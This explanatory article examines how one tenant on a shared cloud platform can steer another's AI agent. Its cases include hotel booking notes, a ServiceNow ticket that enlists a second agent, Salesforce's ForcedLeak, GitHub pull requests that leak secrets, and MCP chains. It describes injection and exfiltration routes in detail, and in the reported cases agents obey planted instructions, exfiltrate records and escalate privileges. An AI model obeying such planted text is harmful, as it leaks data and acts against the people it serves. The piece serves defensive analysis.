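# Cross-tenant manipulation of AI agents in shared cloud environments

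## What does it mean for one tenant to manipulate another tenant's agent?

Cross-tenant manipulation of an AI agent is an attack in which one party on a shared cloud platform changes what another party's agent does or answers. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and change things, for example to look up a booking, send an email or edit a file. Companies rent such agents, or the parts for building them, from providers that serve many customers on the same systems. The attacker often does not need to break a permission check, because the agent already has access to its owner's records and the attacker only has to get it to misuse that access.

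In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial property-management service that their own organisation operates. Many hotels keep their reservations and guest records there, in one database. Each hotel is a tenant, meaning a customer or separated group of users whose data and activity a shared service must keep apart from everyone else's. The service is multi-tenant, which means that one running system serves many tenants at once and separates them by software rules. Most tables have a column that identifies the hotel each row belongs to, and the main rule is that the software filters on that column before it returns anything.

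Suppose a manager asks the agent who is arriving tomorrow and whether any guests have special requests. The model cannot query the database itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that a program carries out. Here the request names a tool, get_reservations, and fills in arguments such as the hotel and the number of rows. The exchange follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which a server offers tools and data to an agent. The server publishes a list of its tools and the arguments each one takes, the application around the model sends the completed call, and the server returns a result. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, dates the protocol to late 2024. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits by July 2026, so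 the hotels' arrangement is an ordinary one.

The returned rows go into the context window, which is all the text the model can use when it produces its next output. The window also holds the manager's question, the operator's standing instructions and the results of earlier calls, and the model receives all of it as one stream. Guests write some of that text, because each booking has a notes field where a guest can enter an instruction as easily as a request for a quiet room. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in content that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else. If the note tells the agent to fetch the same figures for a different hotel, the model may write a second tool call that does so.

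Planting such a note does not always work. When Baig and colleagues tried it with a tool that let the model choose the hotel, Gemini followed the note in 9 of 18 trials and none of the other models did. But Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, still finds prompt injection to be a primary way into company AI systems when it tests them, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). eSecurity Planet, in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved."

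Whether the second tool call succeeds depends on whose access the agent is using. The call carries a credential, a piece of data that proves whom the agent is acting for. In the hotel service, this is a token signed by the identity system. The credential is linked to an entitlement, the full set of tenants or resources that a person or agent is permitted to reach. Most users of the service have a small entitlement, but operators of hotel portfolios have much larger ones, and the test user in the experiment could reach three hotels while working in one. A server that checks only whether the requested hotel is within the entitlement will return the records of all three. Engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority when someone who lacks that authority induces the program to use it.

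### What counts

An attack is cross-tenant manipulation when the attacker and the victim are separate parties on a shared platform, the influence passes through something they share or both trust, and the victim's agent acts or answers differently as a result.

Each condition rules something out. A user who talks their own agent into breaking its rules has no separate victim. A thief who logs in with a stolen password and copies the records has used no shared channel to influence an agent. The requirement that the agent's behaviour change separates manipulation from an ordinary data leak, though in the hotel service both could arise from the same database link. The hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel may point to a guest record that another hotel created. Baig and colleagues found that 15.72% of rows crossed between hotels in this way in the most affected link between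 tables. A query that followed the link without a second filter would leak names and telephone numbers, whether or not an agent was involved. The same link could also carry text in the other direction, so whatever a clerk at one hotel types into the record may later appear in the context window of an agent at another. This becomes manipulation if that agent then follows the text.

A guest who leaves a hostile note is a borderline attacker, since the guest uses the booking service without being one of its tenants. A rival hotel that books a room to leave the note is a tenant, and the note works the same way. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a widely discussed open agent system, separates an attacker who works only through outside content, such as web pages and files, from a "malicious tenant", an authorised user who tries to escape an isolated workspace and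 reach other tenants' memory. This distinction is of little help here, because a cross-tenant attacker may hold a valid account and, without trying to escape a workspace, manipulate another tenant's agent by leaving text where the agent will read it.

### Three boundaries

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Overview and vocabulary* (2014), the international standard for these terms, defines a tenant as one or more users who share access to a set of resources, without specifying who employs them. The users usually belong to one customer, but a customer may also hold many tenancies for different groups within it. ITU's *Cloud computing*, a reference volume from the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives departments as an example. "Cross-tenant" can therefore correctly describe an attack between two unrelated companies or between the finance and legal departments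 of a single firm. Because these attacks are very different, it helps to distinguish three boundaries.

The strongest boundary is the one between organisations, or between unrelated account holders. In September 2026 the security firm Check Point showed that a ChatGPT session in one account could fetch its user's email and deliver it to an attacker's session in another account, through an internal service that both could reach. The attacker both steered the agent and read the victim's data. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes the attack and reports that OpenAI has since closed the path.

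A weaker boundary separates the agents or projects of one organisation. The security firm Varonis found flaws that crossed this boundary in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that someone with basic permissions could take over one agent and use it to control the others and read their chat logs, but only within the same project. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises a chain of flaws in Amazon's AgentCore that likewise let an attacker read and steer only agents in one customer's account and region.

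The last boundary separates the users of one agent. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that runs on company-wide credentials. An employee without permission to open a code repository can ask the assistant for the repository's contents and may get them. An attacker who takes over that employee's account also gains the assistant's access. In this scenario the assistant is used to read data, and nobody outside the company needs an account on the platform.

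Many published results labelled "cross-tenant" concern one of the two weaker boundaries. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) counts business units, customers and partners all as tenants, and its tests use tenants named for finance, engineering and legal. The filter it tests might work just as well between two companies, but the conditions around it would differ. Inside one firm, the attacker is someone with an account there, and one administrator can see both sides and shut the agent down. Between firms, no customer can see both sides. Under ITU's guidance, a provider must filter its logs so that each customer sees only its own records, which is right for privacy but leaves the victim of an attack with records of only its own side.

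The hotel experiment shows that the label alone is not always enough to determine whether an agent crossed between organisations. The agent's tool call crossed a boundary inside one organisation if a single group owns all three hotels in the test user's entitlement, but it crossed between organisations if the user manages the hotels for three different owners.

### Three effects

What the attacker achieves matters as much as where the attack happens. Information security has traditionally protected confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an attack on an agent can damage each of them. Reading harms confidentiality because information reaches someone with no right to it. Steering harms integrity, which Deng and colleagues extend from stored data to the agent's decisions and memory. Disrupting harms availability because the agent or the service behind it becomes unusable when its owner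 needs it. Gaire and colleagues sort the dangers of MCP the same way, placing stolen tokens under confidentiality, tampered tools under integrity and exhausted resources under availability.

An attacker who can steer another tenant's agent cannot necessarily read that tenant's data. In the hotel test, the extra rows went to the test user who had asked the question, and whoever planted the note would have seen none of them. To read the data, an attacker also needs a way to get it out, such as an email tool, a web request or a storage area that both parties can open. The Check Point demonstration was serious because the shared service let information pass in both directions.

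Disruption gets less attention than the other two, perhaps because it looks like a malfunction. In a small example from Deng and colleagues, a false rule planted in an agent's long-term memory made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions. In a Mandiant case study reported by Help Net Security, an accounting agent fell into a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. This was not manipulation, because no attacker was involved, but an attacker who could trigger such a loop could run up similar charges.

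### What tenants share

Providers share components because separate ones are expensive. *Resource pooling*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes how a provider pools its computing resources and assigns them to customers as demand changes. For agents, Arceo and Narsing note that a provider runs N × M deployments if each of N tenants has its own copy of M models, but only M if the tenants share them. With 200 tenants and three models, sharing reduces the number of deployments from 600 to three.

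Goel describes a cloud-hosted agent as four parts: the model, its tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority the agent holds. Several tenants can share any of these, as well as the agent's memory, and influence can pass between tenants through any of the five.

**Content channels** are the sources through which an agent reads text written by other people: guest notes, emails, support tickets, supplier documents and web pages. Shared document search is also a content channel. A search system ranks documents by how well they match the question, and Arceo and Narsing point out that a good match is not evidence of permission. Unless something else filters the results, another tenant's document can rank first and enter the context window.

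**Memory** is what an agent keeps from one session to the next. An instruction in an email takes effect when the agent reads the email, but one that gets into memory can keep influencing the agent for weeks. If several users' agents write to the same memory store, one user's entry may affect another user's answers. A long conversation poses a milder form of the problem when the system checks permissions only at the start, while text from different sources accumulates.

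**Model-serving systems** run the model itself. Arceo and Narsing argue that tenants can safely share a model as long as each request contains only text that the requesting tenant may see. Their argument holds within their threat model, but that threat model excludes attacks through timing and caches, and serving systems use caches heavily. A semantic cache returns an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one, so if two tenants share the cache, one may receive an answer to the other's question. A KV cache stores intermediate results (keys and values) so that a model can avoid reprocessing text it has already read, and a mix-up there could make the model continue from another tenant's text.

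**Runtimes** are the containers and virtual machines in which an agent's code and tools run. Providers have good reason to pack them tightly. Even *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), which proposes a hardened platform for parties that do not trust one another, places many agents inside a single protected virtual machine and adds further isolation within it. Runtimes also tend to give programs ambient authority, which is access they have merely because of where they run or what identity they run under. An agent in a container with cloud storage keys can use those keys even if its task doesn't require them.

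**Platform identity** is the system that determines which agent is which and what each may do. Agents often run under a service account, an identity that belongs to software and has its own permissions, and several agents may share one. Practice is still unsettled; in February 2026 the US standards agency published only a draft concept paper on the subject, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Some identity systems also link tenants on purpose. Datadog Security Labs describe a company that publishes an agent template in its head-office tenant. With only an administrator's consent, a subsidiary's tenant can use the template to create an agent that can change users' passwords. Both tenants in the example belong to one corporate group, but the platform does not require this.

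## Why does a correct permission check not stop the attack?

In the hotel service, the server correctly checks that the manager may read the hotel named in the tool call. An attack can still succeed because the check relies on the manager's permission, even though someone else may have chosen the hotel. Engineers encountered this kind of failure in the 1970s.

### The compiler and the billing file

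Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX, along with a file where the compiler recorded statistics on which language features people used. To let the compiler write to that file, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

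The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. This attack was on the provider, not another customer, and it destroyed data without letting the attacker read any.

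Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. This protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and other things besides files needed protection.

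### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines this as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone with the right to enter, so that nobody has to choose a key. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it gives a file name, and the operating system looks up whether the program has permission. Because the name and the permission are separate, a stranger can supply the name and have the file opened with the program's permission.

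A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder access to it. In a capability system, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Hardy had heard of capabilities before the billing records disappeared at Tymshare, and wrote that the incident convinced him they were necessary.

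Capabilities make a confused deputy easier to avoid, but they do not rule it out. Miller and colleagues point out that a program with several capabilities can still go wrong if it tries each one until a request succeeds. It has to keep track of what each capability is for. A programmer can write that rule into a compiler once, and the compiler will follow it on every run.

### The argument about agents

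Baig and colleagues argue that a language model cannot follow such a rule reliably. They begin with the usual permission check in a multi-tenant service, which they call parameter-mediated authorisation. A caller p sends a request that names a tenant t, and the service looks up E(p), the caller's entitlement. If t is in E(p), the service returns that tenant's rows. Otherwise, it refuses.

A correct permission check is safe only if, for a given caller, the program's code determines which tenant the request names, and an outsider who controls neither the code nor the caller's credential cannot influence that choice. Programmers rarely state this assumption. In an ordinary booking application, the code might take the hotel from the page that the manager has open, and no guest can change the code by writing a note.

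The premise has sometimes failed for ordinary software too. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Developers could fix that in code, for instance by requiring the request to include a secret value that the hostile page doesn't have.

When a manager uses an agent, the model fills in the hotel in the tool call. Its output depends on everything in the context window, including text written by outsiders. The server receives a well-formed request with a valid credential for a hotel the manager is entitled to read. It can verify that the manager may read hotel 17, but it cannot determine from the request whether the manager asked for it.

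Baig and colleagues call a program a stochastic deputy when three conditions hold:

1. It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
2. Its selection comes from a process that does not guarantee a correct choice, so the same input can produce different choices.
3. Instructions and data reach it through a single channel, so anyone who can place text there can compete with the user's own instructions.

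The classical remedy does not work with a single channel, because a program can match each authority to its purpose only if it knows whose instruction it is following. Testing cannot make up for the lack of a guarantee. If an agent passes all of 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1%, but cannot conclude that it is zero. An attacker can also try text that the tester never thought of.

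The hotel case differs from Hardy's because the manager using the agent is entitled to every hotel it can reach. Checking the user's own permissions would therefore let the request through, even though the guest who wrote the note has no such right. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that reaches something the agent may access and the user may not. In its example, an employee gets everyone's salary by asking an agent with access to the personnel database. The same check would stop that request. The description in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) fits the hotel case better: the agent is authorised, but the use is not intended.

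### How far one injection can reach

If the model can name any tenant in the entitlement, then one successful injection can reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every tenant t in E(p).

The symbol ⋃ means "union": all the rows of all those tenants together.

Suppose a platform hosts 2,000 hotels with 5,000 guest records each, and an operator has permission to access 40 of the hotels but is working in only one. The task needs at most 5,000 records, but a hostile note in one of them could lead the agent to any of 200,000 (40 × 5,000), including 195,000 from the 39 hotels the operator was not working in. The permission check still protects the other 1,960 hotels, since the server would refuse any request that named one of them.

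The formula gives an upper limit, and a real attack would probably collect less. If the tool returned 50 rows per call, the agent would need 4,000 calls to fetch everything, and the operator might notice. As in the hotel test, whoever planted the note would still need a way to get the records out. Which boundary the agent has crossed depends on who owns the 40 hotels.

### Small miss rates at high volume

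A provider could leave the tool as it is and try to catch hostile text with a detector, a program that scans what the agent reads or requests. Baig and colleagues object that multiplying any miss rate above zero by the number of requests in a busy service gives an expected number of leaks above zero. Their calculation needs refining, because a detector can only miss an attack when there is one. The expected number of leaks is the number of requests, times the share that carry an attack, times the share of attacks the detector misses, times the share of missed attacks the agent obeys.

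Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service handles 2,000,000 requests a month and that one in 1,000 carries a hostile instruction, for a total of 2,000 attacks. A detector that misses 1% lets 20 through, and an agent that obeys one in ten of those causes two leaks a month on average. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a month is about 86%. Real attacks are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again. A detector that misses a tenth as many attacks would reduce the expected number of leaks to roughly two a year, but each leak could still involve every hotel the user is entitled to access.

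Repeated attempts also matter in published tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a benchmark of indirect injections in which attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they had a 20.0% chance within 15 attempts.

### Could better models restore the premise?

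Models are quickly getting better at resisting prompt injection. Attackers given 15 attempts had a 5.5% success rate against the previous version of Opus, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the same kind of benchmark. If this continues, some operators may reasonably decide that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. But the permission check relies on outsiders having no influence at all, and a low rate of successful attacks does not guarantee that.

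The rate also depends heavily on which model an operator buys. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, against 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. A service with millions of requests has a reason to choose a cheaper model. Strong models can also fail. The security vendor Reco reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed a note planted in a sales record and looked up an unrelated company's deals, although its operating instructions forbade this. Reco's test took place within a single sales system and did not involve a second tenant.

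Some also argue that no amount of training can reduce the rate to zero in current designs. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risk developers can reduce but not remove.

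Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for trusted instructions and untrusted text. Suppose someone tries to tell from those numbers alone which source a piece of text came from, with both sources equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

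½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of numbers are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible method would be wrong 1% of the time.

Some overlap is certain at the input, because the model represents the word "send" with the same numbers in a manager's request and in a guest's note. Deeper in the model, the surrounding text changes those numbers, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there without proving it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides some evidence for the assumption. Its experiments used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to test whether the model was treating a passage as a user's request, a tool's output or something else. Across four model architectures, the result depended on the style of the writing, and the tags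 that mark the source did not reliably separate the roles. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect safety, but the failure rate could still be too low to matter in practice.

The analysis by Pant and colleagues also excludes models that process trusted and untrusted text through separate pathways, and systems in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool call may proceed. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) tries to create a separation through training. It wraps each instruction and each piece of data in a labelled block, and trains the model to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call refers to its label. A hostile note inside a data block should then have no effect. But because the model learns this rule from examples, it only tends to follow the rule unless something else enforces it, and an attacker can look for exceptions.

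### Would narrower entitlements be enough?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that it calls for no new theory. Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, has been standard advice since the 1970s. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that none of the individual principles is new. The reach formula also supports the sceptic. If the operator's credential covered only the hotel they were working in, the reach in the example would fall from 200,000 records to 5,000, and the ordinary permission check would refuse access to the other 39 hotels. Most users of the real hotel service already have small entitlements, so for them the sceptic is largely right.

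For the others, it matters how the provider narrows the access. Goel recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which limit an agent to what its user may access, but an agent acting for an operator entitled to 40 hotels could still access all 40. The formal security goal of Baig and colleagues has the same limit, as they acknowledge. It requires only that every returned row belong to some tenant in the caller's entitlement, and the reach formula counts exactly those rows. To limit the agent to one hotel, the provider has to scope the credential to the task as well as to the person.

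Task credentials are harder to manage. Operators have wide entitlements because they sometimes need to compare their hotels, so there must be a way to widen the access again. If the model can do this by itself, a guest can use a note to make it do so. The operator or ordinary code must set the access instead, for example through a menu outside the conversation. Goel warns that narrow tokens need extra infrastructure and can interrupt legitimate work. Mellafe Zuvic audited three common software packages for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three control which tools an agent can call, but none automatically checks whether the values in a call are authorised.

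David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This would make a guest's note nearly harmless. But once the hotel agent read the note, it would have only a guest's access and could not look up anything else for the manager.

Even a perfectly narrow credential leaves some risk. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that narrowing an agent's authority can stop it from sending data to unapproved destinations or expanding its own access. It also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data an agent sends cannot prevent a leak to an approved destination that outsiders can see. For example, an agent limited to one hotel and allowed to email its guests could still email one guest the records of all the others.

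## How do outsiders' instructions reach an agent through channels it trusts?

Businesses set up some channels specifically to receive text from outsiders. Hotel guests use the notes field of a booking as intended when they write in it, as do customers who open support tickets, strangers who fill in sales enquiries, and programmers who propose changes to someone else's software.

Attacks through such channels usually follow the same sequence. An outsider submits text containing an instruction, and the platform stores it and delivers it as ordinary business data. An agent later reads it while doing a task for an employee, using that person's permissions or its own. If the agent obeys, the result leaves by a route the operator has already approved, such as a comment on a ticket, an email or a request to a permitted website. Each step can look normal, so a defender who checks them one at a time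 may find nothing to block.

### A support ticket that enlisted a second agent

Many companies handle support tickets in software from ServiceNow, which also offers agents called Now Assist. In a test that The Hacker News (2025) reported in November 2025, the security firm AppOmni used a single ticket to take control of two of these agents while they were working for an administrator.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, put two agents in a channel that only the administrator could use. One agent read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and opened a ticket from that account. In its description, Costello instructed any agent reading the ticket to copy into it the description of another ticket, which the user could not read, before continuing its task. If the agent could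 not do this, it was to look for one that could.

When the administrator asked the first agent to process the planted ticket, that agent enlisted the second, which copied the forbidden text into the attacker's ticket. The attacker could read the text there because they owned the ticket. The attack crossed the boundary between users within one organisation. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to email out the contents of records. None of this relied on BodySnatcher, a different ServiceNow flaw that involved a platform credential.

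The first agent could enlist the second because of three default settings. The language model behind the agents supported "agent discovery", which lets one agent find another to finish a job. ServiceNow's software automatically grouped agents in the same channel into one team and marked each agent as discoverable when an administrator published it. Costello found that many administrators did not know about the components that pass work between agents.

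Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction, so both agents in the attack had the administrator's permissions and differed only in their tools. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* inaccurately describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. Goel recommends this on-behalf-of arrangement, but it gave little protection here because the user was an administrator. Giving the first agent few tools did not help much either, because it could recruit teammates that had the tools it lacked.

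ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. When Costello reported the results, ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to make the behaviour clearer, though this helps only the customers who read it. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of the default settings. Customers do control those settings, but a customer who accepts the defaults hasn't actually decided that an agent for summarising tickets should be able to call on one that edits records.

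AppOmni recommends having a person approve each use of a powerful tool, and says the attack works only when tools run without such approval. It also recommends putting agents with different jobs on separate teams, which would limit what an agent could do if it obeyed a planted instruction but would not stop it from obeying. AppOmni (2025) announced a product for monitoring ServiceNow agents on 19 November 2025, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but both recommendations use settings that customers already have.

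### A web form and an expired domain

The ServiceNow attacker needed an account that could open tickets, but an attacker exploiting ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, needed only a web form. Companies keep customer records in Salesforce's software, and its Web-to-Lead feature lets them put an enquiry form on their websites. It saves each submission as a lead, a possible customer for the sales staff to follow up.

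Noma Security found that an outsider could put instructions for the agent in a Salesforce lead form. Salesforce then stored them as customer data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Nothing happened until an employee used Agentforce for routine work and the agent read the lead. The agent could then carry out the instructions and send customer records to the attacker, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025).

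An attacker could get the records out because Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses included an expired domain. The list was part of a content security policy, a set of rules about which sites a page may connect to. Anyone could have registered the domain and received data at an address that Salesforce's software still trusted. Noma blames this bypass, along with weak checks on context and a model that complied too readily, in a passage of its report quoted in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025).

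ForcedLeak let anyone who could reach an organisation's website steer its agent and read its data. A rival company that was also a Salesforce customer could have filled in the form, but so could someone who was not a customer. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw affected every organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on and scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

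Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce had re-secured the expired domain and begun enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs", the only addresses agents may send output to. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* adds that Salesforce advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual submissions. That was sensible, because a hostile lead submitted before the fix could still be in the database.

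The new list doesn't stop hostile instructions from reaching an agent. An agent that follows such instructions in a lead can no longer send records to an unlisted website, but it might still give an employee a false answer or, if it has the tools, change a record. The list also works only as long as the domains on it belong to the owners Salesforce expects.

### Pull requests from strangers

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is even more open to outsiders. Anyone with an account can submit an issue, which reports a problem with a public project, or a pull request, which proposes a change to its code. Some projects now have an agent read these before a person does. The agent often runs in an automated workflow that also holds secrets, such as the keys for publishing the project's software.

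In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described attacks on agents of this kind from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged tested them on the companies' own code repositories with default settings. The attacks crossed the boundary between unrelated GitHub accounts. Meged both steered Anthropic's agent and read secrets.

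A harness is the software around a model that carries out its commands, decides which of them need approval and handles the results. In this case, a stranger submitted a pull request with a plausible bug report that included some commands. The agent asked to run them, and the harness approved them because they looked safe. The agent then posted the output in the discussion below the pull request, as it normally would, where the stranger could read it.

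The harness separately approved running a command that only reads files and posting its output in public. The first is fairly safe if the output stays private, and the second if the output contains nothing secret. Each action broke the assumption that made the other safe, and no check covered reading a secret and then publishing it. A filter on outgoing connections would not have helped, because the agent never had to contact a server belonging to the attacker.

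Anthropic fixed each problem that Meged reported and paid a bounty for it. Meged says each fix showed where the new line between safe and unsafe was, and therefore where to look next, but does not call the fixes careless. By the last round, Meged was recovering secrets through a channel that had survived all the earlier fixes and left no trace in the logs. Meged also argues that paying for one bypass at a time encourages a company to treat every finding as closed while the underlying weakness remains.

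The other two companies, Google and OpenAI, had related problems. When the harness of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, ran a command, it did not enforce a restriction the operator had set. Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. OpenAI's Codex CLI runs in a sandbox, an isolated area with a list of protected files. But when several stages of a workflow share a workspace, a later stage may trust a file written by an earlier stage that was manipulated.

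Novee presented the research in full at the Black Hat security conference in August. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single hostile GitHub issue could let an attacker steal credentials, run code, or carry out a supply chain attack by tampering with software that other people then install. Millions of people install Anthropic's package, so an attacker who altered it could reach many organisations that had never received a hostile issue or pull request.

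Meged describes prompt injection as "just the delivery mechanism" and says the real flaws are in the harness. This may go a little far, since a model that ignored the pull request would also have stopped the attack. But developers can't guarantee that a model will do this, whereas they can make the harness check data again when the next stage uses it, as Meged proposes. For example, before posting any output, the harness could check whether the workflow that produced it had access to secrets.

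Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a similar gap, found while testing a customer's chatbot. The testers typed hostile web code into the chat. The chatbot handled it safely in its normal reply, but the application log kept the original. When the testers asked for a summary of the log, the system loaded the original code into an automated browser, which gave them access to other cloud resources that the application used.

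### An approved domain has many tenants

Companies often try to contain an agent by limiting the websites it can contact. In another Mandiant test, described by Help Net Security, such a limit failed to stop data from leaving. The target was a company's internal assistant, which managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was on the company's list of approved domains, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal repositories and push them to the testers' account.

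The testers addressed the assistant directly rather than through an indirect injection, and someone outside the company would first have needed a way to reach it. The test is more useful as evidence of how code can leave an organisation. The assistant's code went to an account outside the company, and the testers who steered the assistant also read the code.

Approving github.com means approving every account on it, because all of GitHub's customers share that domain. A typical network filter can read the site's name but not the account, which appears only inside the encrypted request, so the filter can't distinguish the company's repositories from an attacker's. The same applies to any shared service where customers can store or receive data, including file storage, email and online documents.

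Capabilities alone would not have solved this problem. The Mandiant testers owned the destination and supplied a valid token for it, as a capability system would have required of Hardy's customer. The assistant also had permission to read the company's code. The system lacked a check on whether data obtained with the company's authority could go to a destination opened with someone else's.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found a similar weakness in Anthropic's Claude in 2025. Claude could run code in a sandbox and, by default, contact only a short list of approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's API, which any Anthropic customer can use. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Rehberger used planted instructions to make Claude save a user's private data to a file and upload it to Rehberger's Anthropic account,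 using a key he supplied. Each file could hold up to 30 MB. The attack crossed between unrelated accounts on one platform, and the attacker again steered the agent and read the data.

Anthropic first classified the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. It later accepted that its reporting programme covered such leaks and that it should not have closed the case. Rehberger suggested that Anthropic limit Claude's network access to the user's own account instead of approving the whole domain. This narrower rule would help even a company that keeps its list of approved domains up to date. In ForcedLeak, Salesforce's list failed because a domain had expired, but Anthropic controlled its domain the whole time, and the weakness came from other customers on it.

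### Instructions passed from agent to agent

In the ServiceNow test, one agent gave work to another on the same platform. Companies also connect agents through shared protocols, such as MCP for tools and Google's A2A (Agent-to-Agent), which lets one agent delegate a task to another. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, argues that an attacker can use the trust between such systems to move from one to the next, and presents this as a new class of attack.

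Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, sets out the sequence:

1. An agent reads content that contains a planted instruction.
2. The agent uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service.
3. It delegates a task to a second agent, which trusts the request because of where it came from.
4. The second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

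The first three steps can happen among one organisation's own agents and services, even if the instruction came from outside. The fourth would let the attacker deal with another company in the victim's name. The attacker steers the agents throughout, but can read internal data only if some of it comes back to them.

An agent early in the chain might have a minor job, such as translating text, and few safeguards, so it may pass on an attacker's instruction as normal work. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a Russian news report, the next agent may then carry out a command it would have refused directly from the attacker. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French article, compares the protocols to rooms whose owners each guard their own door while nobody watches the corridor between them.

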